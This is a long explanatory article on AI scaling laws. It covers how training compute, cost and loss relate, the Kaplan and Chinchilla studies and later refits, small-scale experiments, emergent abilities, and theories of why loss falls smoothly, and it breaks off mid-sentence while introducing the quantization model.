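# How predictably AI capabilities grow with investment, and where extrapolation fails

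## What links spending on AI to what AI can do

AI scaling is the relation between how well an AI system performs and the resources that go into it, mainly computation, training data and model size. Since 2017 researchers have described this relation with scaling laws, fitted formulas that give some measure of performance as a function of those resources. Developers of large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, use the formulas to decide how big a model to train and whether it is likely to be worth the cost.

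The formulas are best at forecasting a model's average error in predicting text, which is not why people buy models. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic observed that this error falls predictably as models grow, but that nobody can predict when specific abilities will appear.

Any forecast of AI capabilities that starts from investment depends on four steps, each of which can fail while the other three hold. Money buys compute, meaning the arithmetic operations that train or run a model. More compute lowers the model's prediction error, which researchers call loss. Lower loss raises scores on tasks, and those scores reflect some ability that is useful outside the test.

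### Loss, worked out on one sentence

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. During pretraining, developers run an enormous body of text through the model and adjust the parameters to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next. Post-training then turns this text predictor into something that answers questions and writes working code. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Raschka (2026) says in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives access to it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it.

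Researchers measure loss on text that they kept out of the training data. Raschka's example is the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose, with invented numbers and whole words for tokens, that a model gives these probabilities to the words that actually follow:

| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| I really | like | 0.20 | 1.61 |
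| I really like | chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The loss is the average of the last column, 2.84. Cross-entropy and log-perplexity are other names for the same quantity. Perplexity itself is *e* raised to the loss, here about 17, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it faced 17 equally likely words. Chang, in *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, a set of university lecture slides, gives the general formula, which for a text of *T* tokens reads

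L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(wᵢ | all earlier tokens).

If a better model doubles the probability of "chocolate" to 0.04, the loss drops to 2.61 and the perplexity to about 13.6. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, but no model can do this on real text because people's word choices are partly unpredictable.

A model's loss depends on the text used to measure it and how that text is split into tokens. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that differences in tokenizers and data sets make it hard to compare one company's models with another's.

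### From a training run to a bill

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. A simple rule gives the total for a pretraining run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens, or C ≈ 6ND.

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes about two, because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The rule leaves out some smaller amounts of computation that grow with the length of the text the model handles at once. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its parameters on any one token, N is the number of parameters in use.

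OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, was released in 2020 and has 175 billion parameters. The blog post *LLM scaling laws and the 680 billion question* puts its training data at about 1.7 tokens per parameter, or roughly 300 billion tokens. Training it therefore took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

Converting that into dollars requires a chip speed and a price. Nvidia's H100, a common data-center chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic usual in training. Real runs use only part of that capacity. At an assumed 40%, one H100 does 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, and GPT-3's training would take about 217,000 chip-hours, or nine days on a thousand chips. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two hourly prices from mid-October: $2.74 from an index of actual transactions, and a median of $3.53 among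 advertised rates. The run would cost about $590,000 at the first price and $770,000 at the second. These estimates cover only chip rental for one successful run, and exclude staff, data, failed attempts and preliminary experiments.

The estimate is accurate to within perhaps a factor of two. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the AI start-up Magic, put the cost of half of GPT-3's compute at about $0.5 million on Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, so the whole run would cost about $1 million. Both figures are well below the several million dollars in a 2020 estimate cited by Ganguli and colleagues.

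The price of compute has not fallen steadily, though, so more spending can fail to buy more compute. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, and that chips available without a long contract were sold out. At the March price, a fixed budget bought about 28% less compute than five months earlier. How efficiently the chips run matters as much as the rental price. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, argues that the compute in a scaling law is best read as "logical compute", an abstraction that leaves out how the hardware does the work. If GPT-3's chips ran at 20% of full speed instead of 40%, training would use the same number of FLOPs and reach the same loss, but cost twice as much.

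### Straight lines on logarithmic axes

Most scaling laws are power laws, in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. They have the form y = a·x⁻ᵇ. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log a − b·log x, the equation of a straight line. That is why charts of scaling laws nearly always have logarithmic axes, on which the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100.

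The table below applies the October transaction price to four sizes of training run. The losses are invented. They assume that each tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the avoidable loss, above a floor of 1.2 that no model can get under. (*LLM scaling laws and the 680 billion question* gives 1.0 to 1.5 as the range for English. Ganguli and colleagues warn that the floor is difficult to estimate in advance.)

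| Training compute (FLOP) | Chip rental | Loss above the floor | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | $0.19 million | 1.00 | 2.20 |
| 10²⁴ | $1.9 million | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| 10²⁵ | $19 million | 0.64 | 1.84 |
| 10²⁶ | $190 million | 0.51 | 1.71 |

Returns diminish steeply in dollars, yet the pattern is perfectly regular, and regularity is what a planner needs.

Estimating the loss at 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP from this table would be interpolation, because that value lies between measured points, while estimating it at 10²⁷ would be extrapolation beyond them. A developer planning its largest run so far is always extrapolating, which magnifies small mistakes about the shape of the curve. Suppose an analyst has only the first two rows, forgets the floor, and draws a straight line through the total losses on logarithmic axes. The line gives 1.82 for the third row, which is off by only 0.02. For the fourth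 row it gives 1.65, which is off by 0.06, nearly half of the improvement that the last $170 million bought.

Ganguli and colleagues reproduce measurements of real models from 2020 in which loss stays very close to a straight line over several orders of magnitude. They compare compute, data and model size to the ingredients of a chemical reaction. Loss improves as expected if all three grow together, but too little of any one limits the gain. A developer who runs short of data can therefore find that more compute improves loss less than expected.

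The relationship between spending and capability shifts when somebody finds a better method. Magic reports matching the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, with about one fiftieth of the FLOP. A curve fitted to the older method would have greatly overestimated the compute needed for that result. Extrapolating from trends over time is riskier still, because they combine the effects of spending and method. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A straight line through the earlier years would not have predicted that acceleration.

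### Predictable averages, unpredictable abilities

Task scores usually come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers call a model's benchmark results its downstream performance, to distinguish them from loss. Ganguli and colleagues found that models with lower loss score better on average across many tasks. This pattern was less reliable for single tasks, and they collected three examples from published results.

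Addition is the plainest example of an ability that small models almost entirely lack and larger ones have. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion version scored 8% and the 175-billion version 80%. Extrapolating from the small models would have led to a forecast of almost no improvement. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%, the models in DeepMind's Gopher family with fewer than 6 billion parameters all stayed under 30%, and the one with 280 billion reached 60%. Google's program-writing models produced correct programs 6% of the time at 68 billion parameters and 13% at 138 billion, after hardly improving over the previous hundredfold increase in size. The addition and MMLU results compare models of widely spaced sizes, so they are poor evidence of how sudden the change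 was, but better evidence that small models' results were a poor guide to what larger ones could do. Researchers call such abilities "emergent" and dispute how much of the suddenness comes from how they score the answers.

Loss can fall smoothly while abilities appear suddenly because loss is an average over everything in the text. Ganguli and colleagues compare it to the weather, where a season's average is easier to forecast than a given day. Suppose one token in 10,000 of the test text is the answer to an addition problem, and a larger model gives the right answer a probability of 0.80 instead of 0.01. The loss on those tokens falls by 4.4, but the average loss falls by only 0.0004, a change too small to see on a chart.

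It is also hard to know what to test for. Ganguli and colleagues gave language models short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked which of them would commit another crime. The models were not designed for this task, and the researchers stress that nobody should use them for it. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, against 66% for COMPAS, a risk-scoring program whose predictions ProPublica had found inaccurate and racially biased. When the descriptions included race, the model's false alarm rate was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, a larger disparity than COMPAS's ratio of 1.92. Both the ability and the bias had grown with model size, and they were discovered only because the researchers thought to test for them.

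Ganguli and colleagues still expected investment to grow. They argued that scaling laws "de-risk" large models because a developer can spend a known amount for a fairly predictable return. But they made this conditional on something of economic value improving smoothly along with the loss, as it did in their own trial, which used language models to recommend films.

Post-training also weakens the link between loss and scores. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be when pretraining ends, but doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that comes after. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to estimate this effect for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score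 that the research group Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. Among reasoning models whose base models had equal perplexity, the score still rose over time at about 52% of the pace of the best open-weight models (range 35% to 75%), so the same loss now corresponds to a higher score than it used to. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies reliably to the leading companies' closed models.

The remaining step, from benchmark scores to useful ability, fails when a benchmark's conditions differ from those in which people use the model. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports steady progress on an index built from the WeirdML benchmark over a period in which other measures sped up. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on that kind of work. A buyer whose engineers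 give the model tools and unlimited retries would learn little from the WeirdML trend, but the other measures might mislead a buyer who has to work within tight limits.

### Three views of the chain

People who study these forecasts fall into three broad camps. One holds that capability follows loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large dataset, and that progress in prediction is therefore what to track. Raschka notes that loss does not measure success at tasks, but is struck by how well it still matches the performance people perceive in practice.

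Others think the abilities themselves are unpredictable, however smooth the loss curve is. When OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss (quoted by Mowshowitz).

The remaining view is that a fitted trend holds only as long as the data, the training method and the measure all stay the same. Magic's fiftyfold saving would then count as a change of method, and the odd behavior of WeirdML as a change of measure. The OpenAI chart may also contain such a break, since GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and Mowshowitz relays a concern that the published figures do not correct for the difference.

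## Training experiments on how loss falls with compute

Researchers estimate a scaling law by training many small models of different sizes on different amounts of text and measuring the loss of each. They fit a curve to the results, use it to predict the loss of a larger model, and train that model to check the prediction. They keep the text source, tokenizer and network design the same, so differences in loss should come from scale.

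Later experiments followed the pattern of two studies from 2020 and 2022. Both found that loss falls smoothly as compute grows, but their advice conflicted on whether to spend extra compute on a bigger model or on more text. Developers who followed the first study built models that were much too large for their data.

### Kaplan's power laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* in 2020. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, ranging in size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. The training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens.

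Loss followed a power law in each of model size, data and compute, as long as the other two were not in short supply. For a model of N parameters with ample data, and for a large model with only D tokens, the fits were

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 and L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095.

Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95. When compute was divided as well as possible between model size and data, its exponent was 0.050, so ten times the compute cut the loss by 11%. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers, which is why a single number can describe a model's size.

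Kaplan and colleagues studied how to divide a compute budget between model size and data, and concluded that "big models may be more important than big data." They found that the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27, where C is compute. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text.

They also calculated where their formulas, which set no lower limit on loss, must fail. Because the recommended amount of data grows slowly with compute, the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows for that many tokens. The two laws cross at roughly 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and a loss of 1.7, though the scale could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Training at that point would take about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, far more than any run in the study. Later the same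 year, GPT-3 used more than a third of that amount.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind asked the same question with bigger models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best division of compute in three ways.

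1. They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time, then picked out the size with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. The best size grew as C^0.50.
2. They fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of many sizes on each, so that a bigger model saw less text. Loss was high for models that were too small or too large, with a clear minimum between. The location of the minimum grew as C^0.49.
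3. They fitted one formula to the final losses of all the runs, which gave C^0.46.

Under all of these estimates, model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, the model should be roughly three times as large and trained on roughly three times as much text.

DeepMind had already trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The three methods gave a best size of 40 to 70 billion parameters for the same compute. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It reached a perplexity of 7.16 on a standard set of Wikipedia articles, against Gopher's 7.75. It scored 67.6% on the MMLU exam questions, against 60.0% for Gopher, and averaged 65.1% on 62 tasks from the BIG-bench collection, against 54.4%. Chinchilla also needs about a quarter of the arithmetic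 for each token, because it has a quarter of the parameters.

Other differences may have affected the comparison. DeepMind also changed the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and kept a higher-precision copy of the parameters during training. In a side experiment on a model of 680 million parameters, these changes alone lowered the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues also warned that Chinchilla's larger training set might contain more of the test text. A smaller trial was a better test of the two scaling laws. For 10²¹ FLOP, the best model size is about 4.7 billion parameters under Kaplan's law and about 2.9 billion under DeepMind's. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

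### The loss formula and the best split

The formula from DeepMind's third method has become the standard way to write a scaling law:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

with published constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. E is the floor, the second term is the penalty for having only N parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on only D tokens.

To find the best split of a fixed budget C, use the rule C ≈ 6ND to replace D with C/(6N). Only N is then left to choose:

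L(N) = E + A·N^−α + B·(6N/C)^β.

Increasing N shrinks the second term and raises the third. The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero:

−αA·N^(−α−1) + βB·(6/C)^β·N^(β−1) = 0.

Multiplying by N and putting D back gives a condition that is easy to check for any model:

α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β.

At the best split, then, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more text. Solving for N and D gives

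N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, and size and data grow in step. Substituting the best N into A/N^α leaves a constant times C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The data penalty shrinks at the same rate, so the whole avoidable loss does too:

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) use DeepMind's unrounded constants to get an exponent of 0.155. With that exponent, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the avoidable loss, and halving that loss takes about 88 times the compute.

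For Chinchilla, N is 7 × 10¹⁰ and D is 1.4 × 10¹². With the published constants, N^0.34 is about 4,870, so the size penalty is 406.4/4,870, or 0.083. D^0.28 is about 2,520, so the data penalty is 410.7/2,520, or 0.163. Adding the floor of 1.69 gives a loss of 1.94.

At the best split between size and data, multiplying each penalty by its exponent would give equal results, but these numbers give 0.028 for size and 0.046 for data. According to DeepMind's own formula, then, Chinchilla should have been smaller and trained on more text. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced the inconsistency to a mistake in the fit.

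Besiroglu and colleagues did not have DeepMind's raw data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a published chart, reading each loss from the color of its dot to an accuracy of about 0.01. DeepMind's published formula fitted these points badly for two reasons. DeepMind had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, and a small change in an exponent matters when the number raised to it is in the hundreds of billions. Its curve-fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best fit, as DeepMind's researchers confirmed. Stopping early also explains why they had reported such a narrow range for the model-size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs.

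The table compares the three sets of constants for Chinchilla's size and data.

| | Published | Before rounding | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.34 | 406.4 and 0.3392 | 482.01 and 0.3478 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.28 | 410.7 and 0.2849 | 2085.43 and 0.3658 |
| Size penalty | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Data penalty | 0.163 | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.92 | 1.97 |

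The two fits predict losses that differ by less than 3%, but they imply very different ratios of training tokens to parameters. DeepMind's fit implies about 70 tokens per parameter, while the refit implies about 20, which agrees with DeepMind's other two methods and with the ratio it used to train Chinchilla. For Chinchilla's compute, the refit gives an optimum of 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens.

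The two fits also diverge as compute grows. At 10²⁶ FLOP, about 170 times Chinchilla's compute, DeepMind's unrounded constants predict a loss of 1.79 for the best split between model size and training data, and the refit predicts 1.88. The first prediction is below the lowest loss the refit allows for any model, even though both fits come from the same experiments.

The refit's exponent for compute is 0.178, so halving the avoidable loss would take about 49 times the compute instead of 88. The refit is still quite uncertain. Its estimate of B is 2,085, with a standard error of 1,293. For runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found that anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter was consistent with the data.

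### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the conflict with Kaplan's result to the schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually during training, and a model performs best if the decline ends when training does. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every model and measured the loss partway through, which made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length.

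Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation and others. They reproduced Kaplan's setup with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then corrected one thing at a time over more than 900 training runs. On one of their two web text datasets, the exponent for the best model size changed as follows.

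| Setup | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's, reproduced | 0.835 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.706 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.602 |
| Also match the learning-rate decline to each run | 0.571 |
| Tune the settings for each size, without any decline | 0.497 |

(Kaplan's uncorrected exponent was 0.88. The better-known 0.73 includes an adjustment for batch size, which his team made after the fact.)

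The first correction is to count the layer that turns a model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which Kaplan's team left out. Leaving it out omits only about 10% of the arithmetic in the largest models that Porian and colleagues trained, but about 90% in the smallest. The omission therefore understated both the size and the compute of the small models, which exaggerated how fast the best model size grows with compute.

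Warmup is the opening stretch of training, when the learning rate climbs from near zero. In Kaplan's experiments, it lasted for 1.57 billion tokens regardless of the model. That could be longer than a small model's ideal training run, so the model needed extra text to get past the warmup. This made small models appear to need a lot of data, so data needs appeared to grow slowly with model size.

The last correction adjusts several settings to the size of the model, including the batch size, which is the amount of text a model processes between updates. With Kaplan's fixed batch of about half a million tokens, the smallest models got only a few hundred updates. Once Porian and colleagues had tuned these settings, the exponent matched DeepMind's, and the law predicted the right size for Chinchilla to within 15%. The declining learning rate, which was DeepMind's explanation, accounted for very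 little of the difference. It lowers the loss but barely changes the best division of compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, still gives the older explanation that Kaplan's result came from readings early in training.

Pearce and Song got most of the way to the same answer with algebra. They took the refitted loss formula and rewrote it in Kaplan's terms, leaving out the embeddings, which are the parameters that represent the vocabulary. In the DeepMind models a good approximation is

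total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3),

where N is the count without embeddings. At a billion parameters the embeddings add only 5%. At 10 million they double the total. Pearce and Song then simulated 20 models over Kaplan's range of sizes and fitted a power law to the results. The exponent came out at 0.78, or 0.74 with DeepMind's original constants, although the formula that generated the data has an exponent of about one half. They confirmed the effect on five real models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. Counting everything gave 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74.

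A similar simulation explains most of the gap between the two studies' exponents for loss itself, which are 0.057 in Kaplan's uncorrected compute fit and 0.155 to 0.178 in DeepMind's formula. Fitting a power law without a floor to the simulated small models gave an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069, close to Kaplan's. This formula treats the unavoidable part of the loss as if compute could remove it, so the loss seems to fall very slowly.

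Pearce and Song regard how parameters were counted as the main cause of the disagreement, and Porian and colleagues show that warmup and tuning mattered as well. All of these errors are largest in small models and shrink in big ones, so they bend the line instead of shifting it, which makes extrapolations misleading. They were also hard to notice. Porian and colleagues found that they nearly cancelled out in Kaplan's plot of loss against compute, which looked almost the same before and after the corrections. A developer could have used Kaplan's curve to forecast the loss of the next small run quite well and still have divided compute badly between model size and training data.

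### What the error cost

Developers had followed Kaplan's advice for about two years. The next table uses the model sizes and token counts that Hoffmann and colleagues list. The last column shows what share of each model's compute would have been enough to reach the same loss with the best split, according to the refitted formula. MT-NLG was a joint model from Microsoft and Nvidia.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute needed with the best split |
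|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 61% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 50% |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 34% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 100% |

By this estimate, about half of Gopher's training compute was wasted, and two thirds of MT-NLG's. These figures are rough because the formula was fitted to models of up to 16 billion parameters, and both of these models are much larger. The estimate may understate the waste for MT-NLG. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because their losses were higher than the formula could fit, and MT-NLG's ratio is not much higher than that.

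A model that is four times too large also costs about four times too much every time somebody uses it. This running cost has since pushed developers toward smaller models trained on more data. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget, and that developers who want a model that is cheap to run deliberately use far more.

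The experiments that exposed the problem were far smaller. Porian and colleagues' tuned experiment used about 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, including the search for good settings. Renting the chips would cost less than $700 at the H100 price and 40% utilization assumed earlier for GPT-3, although small models seldom use chips that efficiently.

### How small can the experiments be?

If careful experiments on small models can save half the cost of a large one, it matters how small the models can be before the results mislead. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling. Most omitted details needed to reproduce their results, and changes in such details could alter the conclusions, including the best ratio of tokens to parameters. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), the survey also found that laws based on models of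 100 million parameters or fewer were unreliable.

Lourie and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, think the small models have been blamed unfairly. Their explanation is poor tuning of hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate. They fitted scaling laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters, checked them on models of 67 million and 134 million, and kept a final test at 268 million. What they varied was the number of combinations of settings they tried at each size:

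- With 4 combinations per size, no scaling law was visible.
- With 16, the pattern had begun to appear, but there was too much noise to estimate it.
- With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated weakly.
- With 256, it predicted the larger models accurately.

Small models need this much searching because few combinations of settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random combinations therefore have a 72% chance of all missing that range on the smaller model, and a 27% chance on the larger one. The range is also wide, since 0.1 bits per character is nearly 0.3 in loss per token if a token averages four characters, which is more than the whole avoidable loss in any of the calculations for Chinchilla above.

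Lourie and colleagues also estimated the number of settings that effectively matter (γ), which fell toward one as models grew. After M random tries, the expected distance from the best loss shrinks roughly as M^(−2/γ). Going from 4 tries to 256 therefore cuts the distance by a factor of 8 if four settings matter, and by a factor of about 4,000 if only one does. Porian and colleagues had seen the same tendency two years earlier. Better warmup and tuning each lowered the loss of their smallest runs by up to 0.5, but hardly changed the loss of their largest.

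A thorough search is feasible at this scale. If data grows in proportion to parameter count, compute grows with the square of that count, so one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million or about 65,000 runs with 4 million.

Other choices mattered less. Lourie and colleagues tried six ways of counting parameters and got a reasonable law from each. They were predicting loss, which can be done even with an inconsistent count. The count was central for Pearce and Song because they were working out how to divide compute, which requires a consistent one.

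The new result is compatible with the survey. Li and colleagues reviewed scaling laws as researchers have usually made them, with limited tuning and patchy reporting. Lourie and colleagues agree that such laws fail at small sizes, but claim that a much larger search will reveal the regularity. Their evidence comes from one team and one family of models, and the final test used a model only eight times as large as the biggest one in the fit, or about 60 times the compute by the same squared rule. A developer who fits a law at 34 million parameters and wants to plan a model of 70 billion has to extrapolate by a factor of about four million in compute.

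Lourie and colleagues warn against extrapolating from small models to much larger ones. They made several independent estimates of the same law, each from 128 runs at the four smallest model sizes. The curves agreed closely near the data but separated beyond it, because each had a very different floor, the loss at which the curve levels off. Small models' losses are so far above the floor that they contain little information about where it is, but the floor makes up most of the predicted loss for a large enough model.

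Lourie and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared two versions of the transformer. The versions differ in where they place normalization, a step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a manageable range. "Pre-norm" networks normalize before each main operation and "post-norm" networks afterwards. Researchers took almost three years to settle on pre-norm. In the new experiments, pre-norm was easier to tune and improved faster over the sizes tested. It stayed ahead if the fit gave both versions the same floor, but if each had its own, post-norm appeared to overtake it at sizes larger than any the team had trained. Lourie and colleagues favored pre-norm, based on the part of the curve closest to the data and on how hard each version was to tune. They recommend using small experiments to learn which design scales better, rather than to pick the one with the lowest extrapolated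 loss.

### Fixed data, fixed methods and nothing but loss

All of these experiments keep the training text the same, or nearly the same. Some evidence suggests that the general pattern holds for other text. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their second method on a different collection of web pages and on computer code, and got exponents for model size of 0.50 and 0.53. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books and Wikipedia, and found that the loss there was slightly higher but fell in parallel. The constants seem to depend more on the text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by the Chinese developer DeepSeek in which the best number of tokens per parameter was lower for higher-quality data. A law fitted to one mixture of text can't be used to predict what a better mixture would achieve, and Lourie and colleagues restrict their recommendations to research on models for this reason.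 Most of the experiments also used each piece of text only once, so they provide little evidence about what happens when new text runs out.

The training method is fixed as well. Kaplan's law described one method, and Porian and colleagues got a different law when they improved that method.

These laws predict only loss, and Kaplan and colleagues cautioned in 2020 that abilities might not improve as smoothly. Small experiments are poorly suited to testing this because, as Porian and colleagues note, most of the abilities of interest are absent at the sizes they trained. Lourie and colleagues instead rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have similar abilities whenever their losses are equal. They confirmed this pattern on a few easy tests but expect it to fail when the data changes.

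Even with nearly the same data, lower loss did not improve every result. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in all 19 categories of a large test collection, including mathematics, but it did worse on 4 of the 57 subjects in MMLU. One of these was college mathematics, where it scored 32% to Gopher's 37%. A few reversals among 57 subjects could be chance, but DeepMind could not have used the loss formula to predict which subjects they would occur in.

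## Theories of why loss falls smoothly while skills can appear suddenly

A formula fitted to past training runs doesn't explain why the next run should follow it. A theory of where scaling laws come from might explain this, and might also help predict when a law will stop holding and which abilities will appear next. One prominent theory describes learning as modeling the data in increasingly fine detail. Another describes it as acquiring separate skills, the most common ones first, which also explains sudden gains in ability.

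### A finer and finer map

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) proposes that a neural network reduces its inputs to points in a space of d dimensions, the "data manifold", and uses extra parameters to divide that space more finely. Suppose, for example, that a model divides a weather map into squares and stores one temperature estimate for each. Halving the width of the squares takes four times as many. Halving the width of cubes in three dimensions takes eight times as many, and the same change in d dimensions takes 2^d times as many regions.

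If N regions of width s fill the space, then N is proportional to s^(−d), and s to N^(−1/d). A network that fits a straight slope within each region makes errors that grow as s². The usual measures of loss grow as the square of the error, or s⁴, so

L − E ∝ N^(−4/d),

where E is the floor. The exponent α is therefore about 4/d. It can be larger if the data has some simpler structure for the network to exploit.

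Kaplan's exponent for language models, 0.076, would imply about 53 dimensions. Halving the width of every region would then take 2^53, or about 9 quadrillion, times as many parameters. This would explain why loss falls so slowly with size and why the line stays straight for so long, since the regions narrow only modestly across an enormous range of model sizes.

The argument would be circular if the exponent were the only evidence for the dimension. Sharma and Kaplan therefore measured the dimension separately, using the distances between a network's internal responses to different inputs. These distances reveal the dimension because a point's second-nearest neighbor is typically 41% farther away than its nearest in two dimensions, but only 1.4% farther in 50.

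"A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold" reports an experiment in which "student" networks learned to imitate random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs. The measured dimension of the data closely matched 4/α, where α is the exponent of the power law by which loss falls as networks grow. When other powers of the error replaced squared error, the exponent changed as predicted. The theory therefore predicted the slope of the loss curve from a separate measurement, rather than only describing the curve.

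The evidence for language is much weaker. In a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 dimensions, not the 53 that the theory predicts from Kaplan's exponent. The result fits the theory only as a bound, in which 90 dimensions require an exponent of at least 0.044, and Kaplan's exponent meets it. Their method is also less reliable above about 20 dimensions. In addition, Kaplan's exponent comes from a formula with no floor on the loss. The refitted Chinchilla formula includes a floor, and its exponent of 0.348 would imply only about 12 dimensions.

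Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) extended the argument to data in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*. As the training set size D grows, the distance from a new input to the nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d), so loss should fall with data at the same exponent as with parameters. Student networks again matched 4/d, but the relation was "less clear" on standard image collections. They also found that merging 100 image categories into broader groups left the exponent unchanged, while adding noise to the images changed it considerably. If language behaves similarly, new training data could change how fast loss falls as well as its starting level.

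### Skills learned one at a time

The map theory describes average loss and leaves out separate skills. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, begin with the skills, which they call "quanta". Their theory makes three assumptions:

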